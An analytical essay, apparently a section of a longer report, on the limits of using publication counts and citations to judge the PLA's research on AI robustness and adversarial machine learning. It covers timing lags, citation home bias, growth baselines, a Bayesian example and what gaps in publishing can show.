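Anyone with access to CNKI could measure how much is missing from it by repeating an old search. Murdick and colleagues found 51,602 papers there from 2010 to 2019, so the same search should find at least as many today. If it found 45,000, about one paper in eight would be gone, and an analyst could check whether the missing papers were mostly on sensitive subjects.

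### Papers and programmes at different times

According to The Strategist, ASPI treats high-impact papers from the past five years as a lead indicator of a country's future technology. This is reasonable for civilian science, where research usually comes before the product, but in weapons work the papers may come after it. If engineers get permission to publish only after a project ends, a run of papers on fooling infrared sensors may reflect a problem that worried the PLA some years ago.

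The public evidence on timing is thin and mixed. The defence tender that matched a military recommendation made nine months earlier may not have resulted from it. The oldest papers that Murdick and colleagues cite on target recognition by the Air Force are from 2006 and 2007. They also cite a 2017 patent from Northwestern Polytechnical University on recognising targets with deep learning. The patent came about ten years later and uses such different methods that it is unclear whether the early papers led to it.

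A five-year window also understates sudden changes. Suppose a country publishes 100 high-impact papers a year on a subject and doubles this to 200 in the latest year. ASPI's five-year total rises from 500 to 600, an increase of only 20 percent. Annual counts avoid this problem, but they are least complete for the latest years.

Publication delays matter little when studying the PLA's main research interests over a decade, but they make it hard to tell whether a particular failure or a new order from the leadership caused a change, because the papers could come before or after the event. Wang and colleagues suggest tracking field tests, exercises and deployments alongside the journals. This would at least show which usually comes first.

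### Citations and large research communities

*China leads research in 90% of crucial technologies* (You, 2025), a Nature news article on ASPI's tracker, reports another problem with counting highly cited papers. Wang Yanbo, a science-policy researcher at the University of Hong Kong, says the method may favour countries with many researchers, because researchers are more likely to cite their compatriots.

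Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2025), in *Paper tiger?*, measured this for articles in 461 leading journals. They defined a country's home bias as the share of its citations that come from home minus its share of the world's publications:

China: 57.2 − 14.9 = 42.3 percentage points

United States: 37.1 − 21.2 = 15.9 percentage points

China had the largest home bias in citations in 18 of 20 scientific fields, and the bias grew over two decades. When Qiu and colleagues corrected for it, China fell from second place in citations to fourth, behind the United States, Britain and Germany.

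Deng, Ma and Liu (2026), in *China's Shrinking Home Bias and Rising Disruptive Impact*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They randomly shuffled the citations between more than 44 million papers, while keeping the publication years and the number of citations each paper gave and received. They then divided the actual share of home citations by the share in the shuffled data. China's ratio was fairly low compared with the other four countries they studied, and it was falling, although it stayed above 1.

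The two studies disagree partly because one subtracts a country's share of the world's papers from the home share of its citations, and the other divides by it. Suppose the country's share of papers grows from 5 to 25 percent, and the home share of its citations from 30 to 60 percent. The measured bias then grows from 25 to 35 points by subtraction but shrinks from a ratio of 6 to 2.4 by division.

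This can explain the opposite trends but not the whole disagreement about China's rank. Dividing Qiu and colleagues' figures still gives China a ratio of 3.8 and the United States 1.8. The rest probably comes from differences in what each team expected to see without bias. Deng and colleagues allow for the year of each citation, which matters because China's output is concentrated in recent years. They also include ordinary journals, while Qiu and colleagues look only at citations to articles in leading ones.

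Neither team gives figures for adversarial machine learning. China's share of top-cited papers in that field, about a third, could be somewhat inflated by domestic citations, and counting only citations from abroad would show by how much. The problem is smaller for studies of the PLA, because most of them count or read papers without using citations.

### Research output and the ability to build things

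Several critics object to using papers to measure technological strength at all. Steven Hai, a political economist at Xi'an Jiaotong–Liverpool University, told Nature that ASPI's tracker is good for measuring academic momentum but cannot reflect a country's overall ability to innovate. David Lin of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American non-profit, gave the example of advanced aircraft engines. China ranks first in research on them, but its engines do not yet match the best American and European ones in performance, reliability or durability.

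Zhang, in *Chinese tech dominance more myth than reality*, similarly argues that innovation builds up gradually through industrial research, of which China has a relatively short history. ASPI concedes much of this, saying in The Strategist that the tracker measures the intensity of a country's research effort, not its current level in a technology. But Wong Leung and colleagues go further, describing high-impact papers as a leading indicator of "strategic intent" as well as research performance.

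Lin's engine example supports the claim about intent. Chinese researchers presumably publish so much on engines partly because the engines are behind and the state wants better ones. If so, the papers are a fair guide to priorities but a misleading one to quality. The same could be true of robustness, since researchers have less reason to write about a problem their engineers have solved. Many papers on securing AI may therefore mean that the problem matters to someone in China, without showing whether Chinese weapons resist attack well.

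### Why growth needs a baseline

Chinese adversarial research grew 105 percent from 2019 to 2024, while Chinese output on all AI subjects grew 119 percent, according to ETO. The growth in adversarial research is therefore not, by itself, evidence of a surge of concern. Its share of Chinese AI research fell by about 6 percent, while its share of American AI research fell by about a third.

The same reasoning applies to a single institute. Suppose a PLA institute published 40 papers on adversarial machine learning in 2019 and 82 in 2024. Its output more than doubled, but that growth only kept pace with the rest of China.

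| Baseline, 2019–2024 | Growth | Papers in 2024 if an institute with 40 in 2019 kept pace |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese research on all of AI | 119% | 88 |
| Chinese adversarial research | 105% | 82 |
| Indian adversarial research | 395% | 198 |
| American research on all of AI | 35% | 54 |
| American adversarial research | −9% | 36 |

The right baseline depends on the question. Comparing the institute's adversarial research with China's shows whether the institute is moving faster than its field, while comparing it with the institute's total AI output shows whether its attention has shifted. If that total rose only from 400 to 700 papers, the adversarial share went up from 10 to nearly 12 percent, so the institute puts slightly more of its effort into the subject even though its adversarial output has not grown faster than the country's.

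Chance also matters because 40 papers is a small number. If papers appear independently of one another, random variation alone makes growth from 40 to 82 compatible with a true increase of about 40 to 200 percent. The institute would need roughly 120 papers before an analyst could say with reasonable confidence that it had outpaced the national trend.

Long periods make the problem worse. Hung (2025) found that the combined US and EU share of AI publications fell from over 57 percent in 2000 to less than 25 percent in 2025, while China's share rose sharply. Chinese publications on almost any subject will show large growth over those years, including subjects in which the state takes no particular interest.

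The baseline for the security forces' robustness papers is the growth in all of their AI papers, which was about 39 percent from 2017 to 2019. The robustness papers would have had to grow faster than that to show a new emphasis.

### What else to look for

If the PLA's robustness papers clearly outgrew the baseline, there could be several causes. The PLA might distrust the AI it has fielded, be getting better at securing that AI, or be preparing to attack other countries' systems. Its academics might also be following a research trend. If any of these explanations is right, there should be other evidence of it, some of which is public.

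If distrust of AI were the cause, units should also be delaying new systems, commanders should be insisting that a person confirm each target, and the PLA should be spending more on trials. Articles should describe failures of particular kinds of equipment as well as general weaknesses of neural networks. There are some such signs, including authors in CSET's 2024 study who feared that untrustworthy AI could kill civilians or fire on friendly forces. But the PLA was also buying DeepSeek-based tools within months of the model's release, which is hard to reconcile with distrust being its main attitude toward AI.

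As competence grows, the kinds of papers published should change. Researchers would move from demonstrating attacks to comparing defences, then to developing test procedures and standards that suppliers have to meet. Contracts would start to specify how well a recogniser must perform under jamming or camouflage, and complaints about testing would become rarer. The PLA Army Research Institute's work on evaluating defences against backdoors is consistent with growing competence, as is the tender for datasets to measure deepfake detectors, but these are only two examples.

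Researchers preparing to attack foreign AI would concentrate on methods that work without access to the target model, and on the sensors that foreign weapons use. Signs of such work would include patterns that still fool a camera after rain or at a distance, authors from electronic warfare units, and purchases of decoys designed to deceive software as well as people. The PLA Daily article on "anti-artificial intelligence operations" shows that at least two military professors have thought about the idea. The work would probably become secret once it began to succeed, so a promising line of papers might suddenly stop.

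If academics were following a fashion, civilian universities and other countries would show the same growth at the same time. Researchers would use the standard public image sets and change subjects when the leading conferences did. The country totals fit this explanation best. Chinese adversarial research has grown at about the same rate as Chinese AI research. Among the leading countries, India's output grew fastest, rising nearly fivefold, and that growth is unlikely to reflect a sudden loss of confidence in Indian weapons.

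These explanations can all be true at once. A professor at NUDT might study adversarial examples because papers on them are easy to publish, win a grant because an officer is worried about drones, and produce a method that another unit uses against foreign satellites. Counting the professor's papers cannot separate these explanations, but checking the grant numbers and tracing related patents and contracts might.

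### How far a surge should move an opinion

Bayes' rule is a way to calculate how much evidence should change a belief. The inputs are the belief's starting probability, how likely the evidence would be if the belief were true, and how likely it would be if the belief were false.

Suppose an analyst thinks it equally likely that the PLA distrusts its fielded AI and that it does not. She estimates that a surge of robustness papers has a probability of 0.6 if the PLA distrusts its AI. If it does not, competence, plans for attack or fashion could still cause a surge, so she puts the probability at 0.5. After she observes the surge, the probability of distrust is

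(0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.30 / 0.55 ≈ 0.55

With these invented numbers, a surge in papers raises the analyst's estimate of the probability of distrust from 50 percent to about 55 percent. Even if distrust were certain to cause a surge, the estimate would rise only to 67 percent, because a surge would still happen half the time without distrust. Counting papers more accurately would not change this.

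An analyst's starting estimate matters more than the surge in papers. A sceptic who began at 20 percent would end at about 23 percent, and someone who began at 80 percent would end at about 83 percent. Both could cite the same papers and still disagree almost as much as before.

Weak evidence can add up. Each observation of this strength multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, so about 12 independent observations would raise a probability from 50 to 90 percent. Counts from ETO, ASPI and CNKI are not independent, because the same authors and research trends affect all of them.

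One observation that would be rare if the PLA trusted its AI would be as strong evidence of distrust as the 12 surges. Suppose an official document showed that the PLA had withdrawn a target recogniser from service after a failed trial. The chance of finding such a document might be only 10 percent if the PLA distrusted its AI and 1 percent if it did not. Finding one would raise the probability of distrust from 50 to 91 percent. A few hours reading the titles of test contracts may therefore reveal more about the PLA's confidence than a larger database of papers.

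### When there are few papers

A small number of papers is no easier to interpret than a large one. Murdick and colleagues left out the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, because they found only 21 papers by its researchers in CNKI from January 2005 to June 2020. That low count doesn't show that the agency lacks interest in technology, because the agency is secretive and its staff seldom publish under its name.

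The People's Armed Police has fewer AI papers than the Ministry of Public Security, and the study similarly takes this as a sign that the force keeps a larger share of its research secret. That may be right, but the force could also have fewer researchers, and the study does not compare the size of the two research staffs.

Wang and colleagues found no journal articles or reports specifically about making military AI politically reliable, although other Chinese government departments have introduced several rules on AI-generated content. They suggest that the PLA assumes any system it uses already meets political requirements, which may be why PLA authors don't write about the subject. The lack of articles probably doesn't indicate neglect, since political control of the armed forces is among the Party's most basic concerns.

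Neglect and secrecy would both result in few papers on robustness, so a shortage does not show which is the cause. Papers on neighbouring subjects can help interpret the gap. If an institute publishes freely on recognising ships and resisting jamming, but never on testing a ship recogniser, it may be hiding the tests or not doing them. If it publishes nothing on any military use of AI, the lack of papers on testing means even less.

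When researchers stop publishing on a subject, that is more informative than if they had never published on it. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. An analyst could look for similar gaps in PLA research by listing the military authors who published regularly on adversarial attacks, then checking whether several at one institute stopped at about the same time while still publishing on other subjects. Authors who had retired or moved to a company would have stopped publishing altogether. Since February 2025 the new rules could also explain such a gap, so this check works best on earlier years.

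### Which questions the data can answer

The table ranks questions about the PLA by how well publication data can answer them, from best to worst.

| Question | How well | What limits the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which AI subjects do PLA researchers publish on? | Well, if the data include Chinese journals | Classifier errors on rare subjects |
| Which institutes have people who can do robustness research? | Fairly well | Inconsistent names and hidden affiliations |
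| Is the mix of subjects changing? | Fairly well within one database | Withdrawn articles and changing secrecy |
| Is robustness a priority for the PLA? | Partly | No count so far, and no view of secret work |
| Is the research meant for defence or attack? | Poorly | The same methods serve both |
| Does the research reach equipment in service? | Poorly | Unknown delays and few public trials |
| Does the PLA trust its fielded AI in general? | Very poorly | Other causes produce the same papers |
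| Does a unit trust a particular weapon? | Hardly at all | The relevant tests are secret |

The answers near the top depend on what researchers do, which their papers record directly. A study that missed a third of the relevant articles would probably still rank the main subjects correctly, as long as it did not miss far more of one subject than another. For instance, Wang and colleagues could say with some confidence that PLA studies of AI in weapons far outnumber those of AI in logistics.

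That example also shows why the PLA's priorities are harder to infer than its research subjects. Judging by the journals, the priority would be weapons, but judging by the news, where units often describe using AI for supplies, it would be logistics. The journals probably show better what the PLA hopes to achieve, while the news shows what it has achieved and is willing to publicize.

The rows near the bottom of the table mostly concern the opinions of people who do not write the papers. A missile crew forms its view of a seeker from exercises, the seeker's maintenance record and what other crews say about it, and may never see an engineer's article on adversarial examples. To learn what crews think, an outsider would need trial results, the rules on when crews may let software choose a target, or interviews with them.
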